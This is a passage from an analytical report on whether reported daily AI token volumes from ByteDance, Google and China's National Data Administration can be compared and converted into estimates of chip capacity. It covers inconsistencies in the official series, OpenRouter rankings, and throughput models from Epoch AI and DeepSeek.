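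ByteDance's total is the one that people most often associate with video, because of its video generator Seedance. At a reported 40,000 tokens per second of 1080p video, 180 trillion tokens a day would equal 4.5 billion seconds, or 30 seconds of video for each of 150 million people. The reported rate turns out to be somewhat low. Volcano Engine's website gives about 308,880 tokens for a 15-second clip from Seedance 2.0, according to TechNode's *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 video model costs about $0.14 per second* (2026). That is 20,592 tokens a second, but at a lower resolution. Atlas Cloud's *Seedance 2.5 API Pricing Compared*, a page from a company that resells access to the model, gives ByteDance's billing formula:

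$$\text{tokens} = \frac{(\text{input seconds} + \text{output seconds}) \times \text{width} \times \text{height} \times \text{frames per second}}{1{,}024}$$

The formula reproduces Volcano Engine's figure exactly for frames of 1,248 by 704 pixels, close to the 720p standard, at 24 frames a second. For 1080p video at the same frame rate, it gives 48,600 tokens a second. At these rates, ByteDance's daily volume would equal 30 seconds of video each for about 291 million people at 720p-class resolution, or about 123 million at 1080p.

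Video that customers pay for seems to make up very little of ByteDance's reported token volume. Seedance brought in more than 1 billion yuan a month by the spring of 2026, according to Cheng in *ByteDance raises Volcano Engine's MaaS revenue target on Seedance 2.0 growth*. At the list price of 46 yuan per million tokens, 1 billion yuan buys about 22 trillion tokens a month, or 0.7 trillion a day. If every customer had paid the lower price of 28 yuan for editing existing video, the total would be 1.2 trillion a day. These estimates put billed video at between 0.4% and 1% of the 120 to 180 trillion tokens a day that ByteDance reported in that period. The revenue figure is a minimum, but actual revenue would have to be many times higher for billed video to make up a large share.

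Video made in ByteDance's own apps could add to this, and ByteDance doesn't appear to publish that amount. But for video to make up half of the June total, Seedance would have had to generate about 290 million 15-second clips a day at the lower resolution. That is more than one for every daily user of the Doubao app, which had a little over 200 million. Around the Lunar New Year, a few months earlier, users had waited up to ten hours for a single clip.

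This makes it hard to accept the common explanation that AI-generated video is the main driver of ByteDance's growth. On the public figures, agents and ordinary text look like the larger part of it. The strategy professor Yang Wei, who named video as the main driver in an article for the Shanghai university SUFE, wrote that one video can take tens of millions of tokens. A 15-second clip in 1080p takes about 730,000, but longer productions can take millions. *激增1400倍的Token背后，中国大模型正在悄悄改变什么？* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 观察者网, gives 5 to 10 million for a 90-second episode of an AI-made drama, presumably including discarded takes. ByteDance also credits video, along with agents, with much of the growth. It may be counting tokens from models that analyse existing video, which could be numerous on a video platform, but it hasn't said so.

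A video token is also a different kind of unit. In the billing formula, it stands for 1,024 pixels of one frame, regardless of how many passes the model makes over the clip. Segmind's *Seedance 2.0 Pricing*, another reseller's page, lists 4K video tokens at about half the 1080p price. Switching from 1080p to 4K therefore quadruples the token count but only about doubles the cost. Editing also raises the count, because ByteDance bills for the seconds of input video as well as the output.

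Prices allow a rough estimate of the resulting bias. If ByteDance's text tokens were worth an average of 1.96 yuan per million and its 0.7 trillion daily video tokens were worth 46 yuan per million, video would account for about 9% of the total value but only 0.4% of the tokens. If price tracked chip time, an analyst who treated every token as text would understate the work by about 9%. The true figure is probably lower, because Seedance earns unusually high margins. Cheng reports estimates of 70% and even 90% in *How Seedance put ByteDance back in the AI race*, although Volcano Engine's head said the actual margin was not that high. An entrepreneur quoted in the same article pointed out that video generation also depends less on fast memory than text generation does, so cheaper Chinese chips can do it. A large volume of video tokens would therefore be weak evidence that ByteDance could produce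 text at the same scale.

### Does a token count measure computing effort?

Google's total can be used to estimate capacity as long as it measures computing effort. The Decoder complains that effort is mostly what it measures, and for hidden reasoning the total does measure effort. If a new model takes 17 times as many tokens to answer the same question, the chips have generated all those extra tokens, even though the number of answers hasn't changed.

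Caching is harder to account for. If a company's coding agents raise the cached share of their input from 50% to 90%, then by the weights above, the same chips can process two-thirds more tokens with the same amount of computation. The company could report rapid growth without installing or activating any more chips. Switching to smaller models has a similar effect. A company that moved its search summaries to a model a tenth the size could process up to ten times as many tokens with the same computing power.

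These effects multiply. A short question with long reasoning takes about 4.2 units of work per token on a large model, while the cached coding request takes about 0.05 on a model a tenth the size, a difference of nearly eighty times. Companies' totals cover many kinds of request, so their averages per token are unlikely to differ that much, but they could easily differ severalfold. The Decoder therefore claimed too much when it called the total a measure of backend computing load. Token counts track computing work best within one company over a few months, when its mix of models and requests has had little time to change, and worst across companies with different businesses.

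### Reasons to inflate the count

Like companies, the Beijing Municipal Government uses large token totals for publicity. Its *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026) cites Doubao's 180 trillion tokens a day among the achievements of the city's AI industry. This is not a production target, but together with the National Data Administration's promotion of tokens as a key indicator, it gives companies a reason to report a bigger number.

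Some employees face pressure to sell or use more tokens. Alibaba Cloud sharply raised the weight of token sales in its salespeople's performance targets and urged them to help clients find uses for tokens, Cheng reports. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, suggested that engineers should have annual token budgets worth half their salaries, and said he would be very unhappy with a $500,000-a-year engineer who used only $5,000 worth. Yang sees a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people make it a target. He mentions shopping bots that haggle with each other and use up tokens without achieving anything. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or more than 20 million per person per day, according to Epoch AI.

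Chinese critics have proposed counting the AI agents active each day instead of tokens. In Global Times' *Token calls exceed 140 trillion* (2026), the computer scientist Zheng Weimin says it would obviously be unreasonable to pay employees more for consuming more tokens. He prefers the agent count, which Baidu's founder, Robin Li, proposed. It might come closer to counting finished tasks, but it would be worse for estimating capacity because, by Zheng's account, an agent's task can take 10, 100 or 1,000 times as many tokens as a simple question.

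Wasted tokens barely distort a capacity estimate. A pointless request from an engineer trying to meet a quota occupies a chip for as long as a useful one, and it shows that the chip was available. The estimate becomes less accurate when a company raises its count without doing more computation. It could do this by including cached tokens that it previously left out, by counting more products, or by converting video to tokens at a higher rate. No one has shown that Google or ByteDance has done any of these things, but outsiders would have trouble noticing because neither company publishes detailed counting rules.

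### What a comparable disclosure would contain

For two companies' totals to be comparable as measures of work, each would have to state at least the following:

- the average daily volume over a named month, and the average length of a request;
- uncached input, cached input and output as separate figures, with hidden reasoning included in the output;
- the volume for each model, or for a few size classes based on active parameters;
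- image, audio and video tokens separately from text, with the formula for converting them;
- the volume from the company's own products, from its employees and from outside customers, and whether it includes other developers' models running on the company's chips.

Companies already collect much of this for billing. ByteDance sets separate prices for cached input, other input and output, so it must count them separately for paying customers. DeepSeek's one-day disclosure gave all three figures for its whole service. American companies would probably most resist disclosing model size, because it would reveal something about their costs to competitors. They could keep it secret and still be more informative by reporting the chip-hours they used for inference, by type of chip. With that figure, an analyst would hardly need token counts to estimate how many chips were in use.

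## Can the counts be added up to a national total?

China appears to be the only country with an official token count. Its National Data Administration has announced a national daily volume several times since 2025. Analysts couldn't get a national total by adding up company figures, because few companies in China besides ByteDance publish any. But the official figures are inconsistent with each other and with ByteDance's, and the administration doesn't seem to have published its counting rules. Token counts are also an imperfect measure of capacity in China, because chips in the United States, Singapore and the Netherlands process some of the tokens that people call Chinese.

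### The official series

Liu Liehong, the administration's head, announced most of these figures himself.

| Period | Tokens per day | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 100 billion | Baseline in Liu's later announcements |
| Start of 2025 | Just over 1 trillion | Digital China Summit, April 2026 |
| End of June 2025 | Over 30 trillion | State Council press conference, 2025 |
| End of 2025 | 100 trillion | Liu's remarks to reporters, March 2026 |
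| March 2026 | Over 140 trillion | Liu's remarks to reporters, March 2026 |

TechNode (2025) reported the June 2025 figure, and Fujian government (2026) reported the one for the start of that year. The last two come from *China's Daily Token Usage Jumps 40% in Three Months* (Zhu, 2026). *指数级增长 2025年我国词元调用量约21100万亿* (刘 and 刘, 2026) reports a sixth official figure, about 21,100 trillion tokens for the whole of 2025, from the administration's yearly survey of data resources.

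Officials kept using the March figure for months. The deputy head of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, cited it in July, according to TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026). CAICT used it again in an August report on energy-efficient computing, which 文's *绿色算力发展研究报告* (2026) summarises. It was still the headline number when the World Internet Conference launched its blue books in November, according to 人民网's *日均词元调用量增长超千倍 我国智能经济增长态势强劲* (2026). The figure was then eight months old, and if volume had kept growing by 40% a quarter, as it did up to March, it would have more than doubled by then.

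### How the administration collects its figures

国家数据局's *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025), the official rules for its yearly survey, is the most detailed public account of how the administration collects data. Organisations submit online forms covering the previous calendar year by 28 February. Provincial data offices check most of the returns, while the central state-owned companies collect figures from their own subsidiaries. A technology company must take part if it earns at least 20 million yuan a year from its main business and spends at least a tenth of that on data technology. Other companies must take part if they earn at least 100 million yuan and run their own data centre or private cloud. The survey leaves out Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan.

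The January 2025 survey forms contain no question about tokens. Technology companies report how many large models they have and how many times a week people use them, but converting that into a token volume would require knowing the length of each use. The administration may have added a token question later, since it published the figure of 21,100 trillion tokens in the survey's report for 2025.

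The daily series must have another source, because Liu gave an average for March 2026 on 24 March, eleven months before companies' returns for that year are due. The administration may have asked the few companies that run most of the models, which would be the simplest way to get such a number quickly, but it could equally be relying on a research institute's estimate.

The survey rules show that a national token count could leave some tokens out, which is one risk of relying on it. The previous year's survey had 14,400 valid responses from nearly every industry, according to 全国数据资源统计调查工作组's *全国数据资源调查报告（2024年）*. If the administration counted tokens through the same survey, a large cloud's return would include the tokens it sells to small companies, but the count would miss tokens that a small company processes on its own server.

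The other risk is double counting. For stored data, the rules require cloud companies to leave out whatever they hold for customers, so that only the customer reports it. Tokens need a similar rule. When a company builds an app on a model that Alibaba hosts, both could report the same tokens, and the national total would then overstate the work that Chinese chips had done. There seems to be no public document on how the administration handles this.

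The survey also collects each organisation's computing power in trillions of operations per second, which is closer to a measure of capacity. But the definition counts AI chips together with ordinary processors and doesn't specify the numerical precision, even though a modern AI chip performs several times as many operations per second at low precision as at high precision.

### The yearly total doesn't fit the daily figures

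A total of 21,100 trillion tokens in 2025 works out to 58 trillion a day on average. That is hard to square with a daily volume that began the year at 1 trillion, reached 30 trillion at the end of June and ended the year at 100 trillion. Joining those three points with straight lines gives

$$\frac{1+30}{2}\times 181+\frac{30+100}{2}\times 184\approx 14{,}800 \text{ trillion}$$

If daily volume grew at a steady percentage rate between the points, the total would be even lower, about 12,200 trillion tokens. The published total is therefore roughly 40% to 70% higher than the daily figures imply. To reach it, China's daily volume would have had to jump from 30 trillion tokens to almost 100 trillion at the beginning of July and stay there for six months.

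The June figure might have been too low, since Liu announced it before that year's survey. But even without it, the daily figures add up to less than the reported yearly total. A steady rise from 1 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day gives 18,400 trillion for the year, and the "exponential growth" that officials described would give only about 7,800 trillion. The yearly total probably comes from a broader count than the daily figures.

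ByteDance's numbers support this. Interpolating between the figures it published for its Doubao models gives roughly 9,000 trillion tokens for 2025, a little over 40% of the national total for the year. If Doubao had the same share in December, when it processed 50 trillion tokens a day, the national volume that month would have been about 120 trillion a day instead of the official 100 trillion.

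The figure for the start of 2025 also looks low. Doubao's volume rose about a hundredfold between May 2024 and March 2025. If it grew at a steady percentage rate, Doubao alone was processing 4 or 5 trillion tokens a day in January 2025, when the official count for the whole country was over 1 trillion. The official wording could literally cover a total as high as 5 trillion, but it would be an unusual way to describe one.

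### Doubao's share of the total

Two national totals are cited for June 2026, 175 trillion and about 500 trillion tokens a day. The table compares them, and the earlier official figures, with Doubao's volume at about the same time.

| Date | National total per day | Doubao per day | Doubao's share | Left for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 30 trillion | 16.4 trillion (May) | 55% | 14 trillion |
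| December 2025 | 100 trillion | 50 trillion | 50% | 50 trillion |
| March 2026 | 140 trillion | 120 trillion | 86% | 20 trillion |
| June 2026, narrower total | 175 trillion | 180 trillion | 103% | Less than nothing |
| June 2026, broader total | 500 trillion | 180 trillion | 36% | 320 trillion |

The first three rows aren't credible at face value, because they would mean that every other model in China lost more than half its traffic between December and March. The use of AI agents was growing fast in that period, and Xiaomi's model alone passed 1 trillion tokens a day by early April, according to CnTechPost.

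Yang's article for SUFE took the March figures at face value and concluded from Doubao's 120 trillion tokens out of 140 trillion that one company dominates Chinese AI use. ByteDance may be far ahead of its rivals, but the 86% share is meaningful only if the government and ByteDance count the same things, and the narrower June total makes that very doubtful. A gap of 5 trillion could come from rounding, or from comparing a monthly average with a more recent daily rate, but neither explanation would account for the tokens of Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and the rest of the country.

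The official count must therefore leave out some tokens that ByteDance counts. It might omit tokens from ByteDance's own apps, its internal use, or its servers abroad. Neither side gives enough detail to tell.

Cloud-market figures don't necessarily contradict Doubao's large share, because they cover a much smaller total. KrASIA's *Doubao usage surges past 30 trillion tokens* (2025) reports that the research firm IDC credited Volcano Engine with 49.2% of token processing in China's cloud market in the first half of 2025. The 1,944 trillion tokens that Securities Times reported for China's public clouds in 2025 are only about 9% of the government's total for that year. The other 91% presumably consists of companies' own apps, their internal use and models that organisations run on their own servers. Volcano Engine could have half of the tokens sold through clouds while ByteDance as a whole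 has a larger or smaller share of everything else.

### 175 trillion or 500 trillion

The broader June total first circulated in Chinese media in August. In October, CAICT's AI institute and other organisations published a monitoring report with about the same number. According to 金融界's *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026), an AI-generated news item about the report, the June total was nearly four times the volume of December 2025.

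观察者网 printed both June totals in one chart, describing the 175 trillion as the daily average of an officially monitored core and the 500 trillion as an estimate with wider industrial boundaries. It didn't say which companies or uses belong to the core, or who made the wider estimate. The term token "calls" doesn't distinguish the two totals either, because Chinese reports use it for the official series and Securities Times used it for the 500 trillion.

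A fixed difference in scope can't explain the gap. CAICT's "nearly four times" implies a December volume of a little over 125 trillion, perhaps 130 trillion, compared with the official 100 trillion. So the broader count was only about a third larger than the official one in December but almost three times as large in June. The usage included only in the broader count would have had to grow from about 30 trillion tokens a day to 325 trillion in six months. That is conceivable if, say, agent use grew rapidly, mainly on companies' private servers. It seems more likely that one of the counts changed its coverage, or that the 175 trillion figure doesn't continue the official series.

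For the country as a whole, the broader total is easier to believe:

- It is large enough to contain Doubao. On CAICT's basis, Doubao had about 40% of the national volume in December and 36% in June, a far steadier share than the official series gives.
- The December volume it implies is close to the 120 trillion suggested by the government's yearly total.
- In July 2026 a spokesman for the National Bureau of Statistics of China said that daily volume had reached "several hundred trillion" (数百万亿). Nobody would normally describe 175 trillion that way.

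The narrower total also grows too slowly. Its daily count rose by 35 trillion tokens between March and June, while Doubao's alone rose by 60 trillion. None of this shows that 500 trillion is accurate. That figure leaves 320 trillion tokens a day for companies and organisations that publish almost nothing, and any double counting would be hidden in that remainder.

The choice of total greatly affects estimates of how China's capacity is changing. Dividing June's 500 trillion by the official 100 trillion for December gives fivefold growth in half a year, but the two figures come from different counts. CAICT's own comparison gives a little less than fourfold growth, and the narrower total gives 1.75-fold. Official computing power grew 2.8-fold over the year to June, so if tokens grew fourfold, a factor of about 1.4 or more must have come from something other than new hardware. If they grew 1.75-fold,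 new hardware alone could account for all of the growth.

For June 2026, a cautious analyst could use Doubao's 180 trillion tokens as a minimum for Chinese companies and the 500 trillion as a rough central figure. The minimum has the advantage that a named company has vouched for it. The central figure is 2.8 times as large, so the choice between them changes the implied number of chips by the same factor, before accounting for any uncertainty about the chips themselves.

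### Is there an American or a world total?

No American agency or industry body seems to publish an equivalent of the Chinese total, and adding up the companies' figures doesn't produce one. The latest figures from Google, OpenAI and Microsoft come to about 115 trillion tokens a day, but they date from different times between mid-2025 and May 2026 and leave out ChatGPT and everything from Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. The sum is also a total for American companies rather than for the country, because Google serves users worldwide from data centres in many countries.

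Without a national total, it is easy to compare counts that cover different kinds of use. Yang compared China's 140 trillion tokens a day with 14 trillion for Google and 8.6 trillion for OpenAI. Both American figures cover only API use, while most of China's volume seems to come from outside APIs. Google's total across all its services would have been a fairer comparison. It had already reached 43 trillion a day in October 2025, about three times the figure Yang used.

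Exponential View, a technology newsletter, has estimated worldwide volume at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 440 trillion a day. That is less than CAICT's figure for China alone in June 2026. The estimate is more consistent with the official Chinese series, which put China at 140 trillion a day in March. Adding Google's 105 trillion in May gives 245 trillion, which leaves about 195 trillion for every other company in the world. Volumes were growing so fast that the estimate could still be compatible with CAICT's count if it describes an earlier quarter. If it describes the middle of 2026, either it is far too low or the two figures measure different things.

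### Where the chips are

A token can involve several countries. The developer of the model may be in one, the customer in another and the chips in a third. Only the location of the chips bears directly on how much AI a country could run on its own territory. (A government might also care about chips abroad that its companies control, but that is a separate quantity.)

Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often run on American chips. Amazon's cloud offered DeepSeek-R1 from data centres in Virginia, Ohio and Oregon, according to Liao in *China's Token Exports Are Exploding*. By February 2026 it also sold access to models from MiniMax, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba, and Microsoft and Google offered DeepSeek's models too. Smaller American hosts such as DeepInfra do the same. In each case, the work uses American capacity, the customer pays the host, and the Chinese developer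 may earn nothing.

Weijin (2026), in *Chinese Token Export*, counts tokens as Chinese exports only if China controls the chips and electricity as well as the model, and the revenue comes from abroad. By that test, most of what people were calling token exports in early 2026 was the export of models. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro came closer, because at the time only Xiaomi served it. But Xiaomi ran it from Singapore and the Netherlands as well as from China, so nobody outside the company could tell how many of the tokens came from Chinese data centres. Weijin also notes that Xiaomi released the next version openly, so other companies could host it too.

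China does export tokens. MiniMax gets more than 70% of its revenue from outside China and serves 214,000 companies and developers in over 100 countries and regions. To the extent that it serves foreign customers from servers in China, they are using Chinese capacity. Chinese state media promote this business, and Global Times cited the 140 trillion tokens a day as a reason for confidence in "token going global". But officials haven't said how much of that total foreigners account for, so it can't be used to measure exports.

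The table shows how each case would affect a ranking by model origin, chip use and the official Chinese count. The last column is partly inferred.

| Case | Origin of the model | Location of the chips | In China's official total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese bank runs DeepSeek's model on its own servers | China | China | Unclear |
| A Chinese customer uses Doubao through Volcano Engine | China | Mostly China | Probably |
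| An American developer uses DeepSeek-R1 through Amazon | China | United States | Probably not |
| A European developer uses Xiaomi's service from Dutch servers | China | Netherlands | Unclear |
| A foreign company uses MiniMax's service from Chinese servers | China | China | Probably |

Public data from one platform, OpenRouter, suggests that counting work done abroad would distort the Chinese total only modestly. In late November 2026, Chinese models were processing about 24 trillion tokens a day for OpenRouter users. Even if all that work had taken place abroad and the government had counted it anyway, it would have added less than 5% to a national total of 500 trillion a day. But OpenRouter, the only platform with public data, doesn't record Chinese companies' direct sales to foreign customers or the foreign use of Chinese apps. ByteDance doesn't appear to say how many of Doubao's tokens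 it processes outside China, and its share of the national total is large enough for that missing figure to matter.

### What OpenRouter's country rankings compare

The most lopsided comparison of the two countries is a weekly ranking reported in EconoTimes' *China's AI Models Record 165.94 Trillion Token Calls as Global Volume Rises* (2026). It showed Chinese models processing 165.94 trillion tokens and American models 13.94 trillion in the week of 23 to 29 November 2026, a ratio of 11.9 to 1. The article presents these numbers as global use and doesn't name a platform. The figures appear to continue a series that Yang attributes to OpenRouter, in which Chinese models led by 12.96 trillion to 3.03 trillion in the week to 5 April.

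The ratio is probably wrong even for OpenRouter. The article gives a total of 252 trillion tokens for the week, which leaves about 72 trillion assigned to neither Chinese nor American models. Models from other countries can hardly account for that many. 观察者网 reported that over a 30-day period in autumn 2026, Chinese models had 66.8% of OpenRouter's tokens and American models had 31.5%, which leaves less than 2% for all others. The weekly count gives Chinese models almost the same share, 65.8%, but American models only 5.5%. If most of the unassigned tokens came from American models, the two sources would agree, and Chinese models would lead by about two to one.

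One likely reason for the missing tokens is that whoever compiles the weekly figures adds up only the most popular models. Liao does this at one point, comparing four Chinese models with the total for the ten most popular. This method undercounts a country whose use is spread over many models, and it produces sudden jumps when a model enters or leaves the top group. According to EconoTimes, the Chinese figure rose by 49% in one week while the American one fell by 27%, which is faster than any country's stock of chips changes. Price cuts also move the rankings, and Weijin attributes some surges in the use of Chinese models to discounts and free access.

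Even if corrected to two to one, the ranking would still compare models by country of origin. Most of the customers are outside China. Liao cites a study of OpenRouter's traffic in which accounts billed in the United States used 47% of the tokens, those billed in Singapore 9% and those billed in China 6%. Only 5% of the tokens came from prompts in simplified Chinese. Yang reports that OpenRouter's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, said Chinese models are "disproportionately represented in agent workflows run by US companies". When an American host processes tokens from those workflows, the ranking counts work done on American chips as China's.

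Liao errs in the other direction by concluding that people outside China use about three times as many tokens from Chinese open models as people inside China do. That could be true of OpenRouter, but he applies it to the world. Chinese customers have little reason to buy Chinese models through an American marketplace when they can get them from domestic clouds or apps. In the spring of 2026, OpenRouter processed 3 or 4 trillion tokens a day across all customers, while the official count for China was 140 trillion.

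Spending gives a different ranking again. 观察者网 reports that Chinese models had 65% of OpenRouter's tokens in September 2026 but only 30% of what developers spent. On average, a token from a Chinese model therefore brought in less than a quarter as much as a token from other models. American companies' larger margins and larger models probably both contribute.

OpenRouter is also a small part of the market, especially the American market. The 13.94 trillion tokens a week it handles for American models come to about 2 trillion a day. Google's API alone was processing 46 trillion a day in October, more than the 36 trillion a day that OpenRouter handled in late November for models from every country.

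## How many chips does a reported token volume imply?

ByteDance's Doubao models were processing 180 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, as 李 reported. The number of chips that volume would take depends on which published processing rate an analyst uses. It would take about 100,000 H100e based on a theoretical model by Epoch AI, about 420,000 Nvidia H800s based on a day of DeepSeek's operating records, or more than 9 million H100e based on a rule of thumb in ChinaTalk's estimate. Epoch AI's model is the most detailed, and its formulas show why the number of tokens per chip-hour varies so much.

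### Epoch AI's model of a rack

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens Nvidia's newest chips could serve. The estimate's basic unit is the GB200 NVL72, a rack that links 72 Blackwell chips. The rack can perform 720 petaflops (720 million billion operations a second) at 4-bit precision and read 576 terabytes a second from memory. Epoch assumes it serves Kimi K2.6, a model with 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. In the basic case, every request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and every user must receive at least 35 tokens a second.

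The model assumes that chips can calculate and move data at the same time, so each stage takes as long as the slower of the two:

$$t = \max(t_{\text{compute}},\ t_{\text{bandwidth}})$$

During prefill, the rack needs two operations per active parameter for each token, plus the operations for attention, the step in which the model relates a token to the ones before it. For a batch of *B* users, the computing time is

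$$t_{\text{compute}} = B \times \text{input length} \times \left(\frac{2N_{\text{active}}}{F_4} + \frac{2\,(d_k + d_v)\,L\,h\,n}{F_8}\right)$$

Here *F*₄ and *F*₈ are the rack's speeds at 4-bit and 8-bit precision, and *L* is the number of tokens in the context. The model has *n* layers with *h* attention heads each, and *d*ₖ and *d*ᵥ are the sizes of the vectors each head compares and combines, respectively. For 8,000 input tokens, the total is about 1 millisecond per user, including about 0.7 milliseconds for the weights.

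Moving the data takes far less time than the arithmetic. The rack reads the weights once for the whole batch. They take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each, so reading them takes 0.9 milliseconds, and writing each user's KV cache adds almost nothing. Arithmetic therefore limits prefill speed when there are more than a few users.

During decode, the rack reads the weights again for every output token, along with each user's KV cache, which averages 265 megabytes in this case. For 1,000 output tokens, the reading time is

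$$t_{\text{bandwidth}} = 1{,}000 \times \frac{500\text{ GB} + 265\text{ MB} \times B}{576\text{ TB/s}} \approx 868 + 0.5B \text{ milliseconds}$$

A larger batch spreads the fixed 868 milliseconds over more requests. This matters especially for models like Kimi and DeepSeek's, which consist of many "experts", or groups of weights, and use only a few of them for each token. As Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains, different requests use different experts, so a moderately large batch already makes the chips read nearly the whole model. A service needs many simultaneous users to make that reading efficient.

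The cache is small for a model this size because Kimi uses multi-head latent attention, which stores the cache in compressed form. Compression reduces memory traffic but adds arithmetic. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) found that this design does over a hundred times as much arithmetic per byte read as standard attention. In Epoch AI's numbers, decode arithmetic takes 0.3 to 0.5 milliseconds per user, about as long as reading the cache. Reading an uncompressed cache would take much longer, and outsiders don't know how OpenAI, Google or Anthropic build their caches.

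### Overlap, drafting and calibration

Prefill leaves the memory links mostly idle, while decode leaves the arithmetic units underused. A technique called chunked prefill fills the gap by processing the next batch's input while the current batch generates its output. The time for a full cycle is then the larger of total computing time and total reading time:

$$t_{\text{cycle}} \approx \max(1.5B,\ 869 + 0.5B) \text{ milliseconds}$$

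Since each user receives 1,000 tokens per cycle, the rack's output is

$$\text{output tokens per second} = \frac{1{,}000 \times B}{t_{\text{cycle}}}$$

with the cycle time in seconds. Output grows with the batch up to about 870 users, where it reaches roughly 667,000 tokens a second. Without the overlap, the same batch would get only about 400,000. Beyond 870 users arithmetic is the limit, so a bigger batch just makes everyone wait longer. For requests with 25,000 input tokens, the limit comes at about 130 users, because attention takes up more of the computing time.

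(Epoch AI puts decode arithmetic at 0.3 milliseconds per user in one place and uses 0.5 in the combined formula. The lower value would raise the maximum by about 15%, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.)

Providers also use speculative decoding. A small draft model predicts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in one pass, accepting those that match its predictions. Each accepted token saves a full read of the weights. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decode speed at a fixed batch size and multiplies total throughput by 1.6 to 2. Speculative decoding helps only while memory is the bottleneck, so it mainly lets a rack approach its maximum throughput with fewer users.

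Real systems are slower than these formulas predict. Epoch AI compared its predictions with 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5 from SemiAnalysis' InferenceX project. K2.5 appears to have the same architecture as K2.6. On average, the uncorrected formulas predicted five times the measured throughput, though they were closer for the fastest runs. Epoch AI then fitted three corrections to the time users waited for their first token and for each later one. In the best fit, chips achieved 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per token.

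These corrections reduced the estimate for a GB200 rack from 640,000 output tokens a second to 400,000. Even the fastest Kimi benchmarks used far fewer chips than a full rack, so Epoch AI had to assume that its corrections would still hold at a scale where nobody had tested them.

### What the world's Blackwell chips could serve

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 1.9 million GB200 and 1.5 million GB300 chips, which together made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI calculated how many tokens these chips could serve if all of them ran Kimi K2.6 in 72-chip racks. Its results count only output tokens. The last two columns add the input tokens and compare the total with Google's 1.2 billion tokens a second.

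| Input and output per request | Output tokens per second | Input and output tokens per second | Google's volume as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion | 0.7% |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion | 0.8% |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 65 billion | 1.9% |

Epoch AI's comparison for Google assumes short requests. It estimates that Google generates 130 million output tokens a second, under 1% of the 20 billion that the chips could generate. Dividing 1.2 billion by 20 billion would give 6%, which is too high because the 1.2 billion includes input tokens and the 20 billion counts only output.

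Epoch AI seems to make a similar mistake with its global figure of about 5 billion tokens a second. It concludes that the Blackwell chips could serve this volume "at least in our short- and medium-context settings". It needs that qualification only if all 5 billion are output tokens. If they include input, as Google's total very likely does, serving them would take less than a tenth of the chips' capacity even with the longest requests.

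Long requests could become a constraint if software engineers used AI more heavily. About 14 million of them use it daily. Epoch AI estimates that they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second if they used it as heavily as Meta's employees do, or as heavily as some Apple engineers are allowed to. The chips could supply all of that with 8,000-token inputs. With 128,000-token inputs, they could supply the low end but only an eighth of the high end.

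The capacity figures include many chips that were training models and some that were not running at all. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that a chip typically enters use between half a quarter and two quarters after its sale. Because sales are growing quickly, that delay could leave a substantial part of the stock waiting for installation.

### DeepSeek's production figures

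DeepSeek provides the best public check on theoretical estimates because it reported both the tokens and the chips for a working service. On the day it described, its V3 and R1 models ran on an average of 226.75 servers (1,814 H800s) and processed 608 billion input tokens and 168 billion output tokens. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips but the same peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic.

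At the stated speeds per server (73,700 input tokens a second or 14,800 output tokens a second), the day's input would require 95.5 servers and its output 131.4. The total of 226.9 closely matches the published 226.75, so the speeds are averages over all the time the servers were in service, including any slack, rather than the speeds of fully loaded machines. Output took 58% of the chip time but made up only 22% of the tokens.

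DeepSeek reached these speeds by spreading the experts over many chips, 144 for each decode group and 32 for each prefill group, so that each chip stored only a few. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens a second. At that speed, the day's output implies about 93,000 answers in progress at any moment, or nearly 90 per decode chip. A small company with the same hardware but only a few hundred users would get far fewer tokens from each chip.

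Outside engineers have confirmed that such speeds are possible. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a test on 96 H100s with 2,000-token inputs. Each eight-chip server processed 52,300 input tokens a second in prefill or 22,300 output tokens a second in decode. DeepSeek's own servers processed input faster because more than half of it came from a cache. They generated output more slowly, perhaps because requests were longer and traffic varied during the day.

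### Doubao's 180 trillion tokens in chips

None of the three sources converts Doubao's volume into a number of chips. The calculations below do so by dividing Doubao's hourly volume, 7.5 trillion tokens, by each source's figure for tokens per chip-hour.

At ChinaTalk's rate of roughly 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, the result is about 9.4 million H100e. A reader who commented on ChinaTalk's article applied the same rate to China's official figure of 140 trillion tokens a day, got 7.3 million H100e, and asked how that was consistent with the article's much lower total.

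At DeepSeek's average of 17.8 million tokens per H800-hour, Doubao would need an average of about 420,000 H800s in service. Covering a daily peak like DeepSeek's would take around 515,000.

Epoch AI puts capacity for short requests at 180 billion input and output tokens a second from 3.4 million chips. Its documentation defines H100e by comparing 8-bit speeds, which makes a GB200 equal to 2.53 H100e. The figures for GB300 clusters imply the same value. The 3.4 million chips are therefore about 8.6 million H100e, each processing about 75 million tokens an hour. At that rate, Doubao would need about 100,000 H100e, or roughly 39,000 Blackwell chips.

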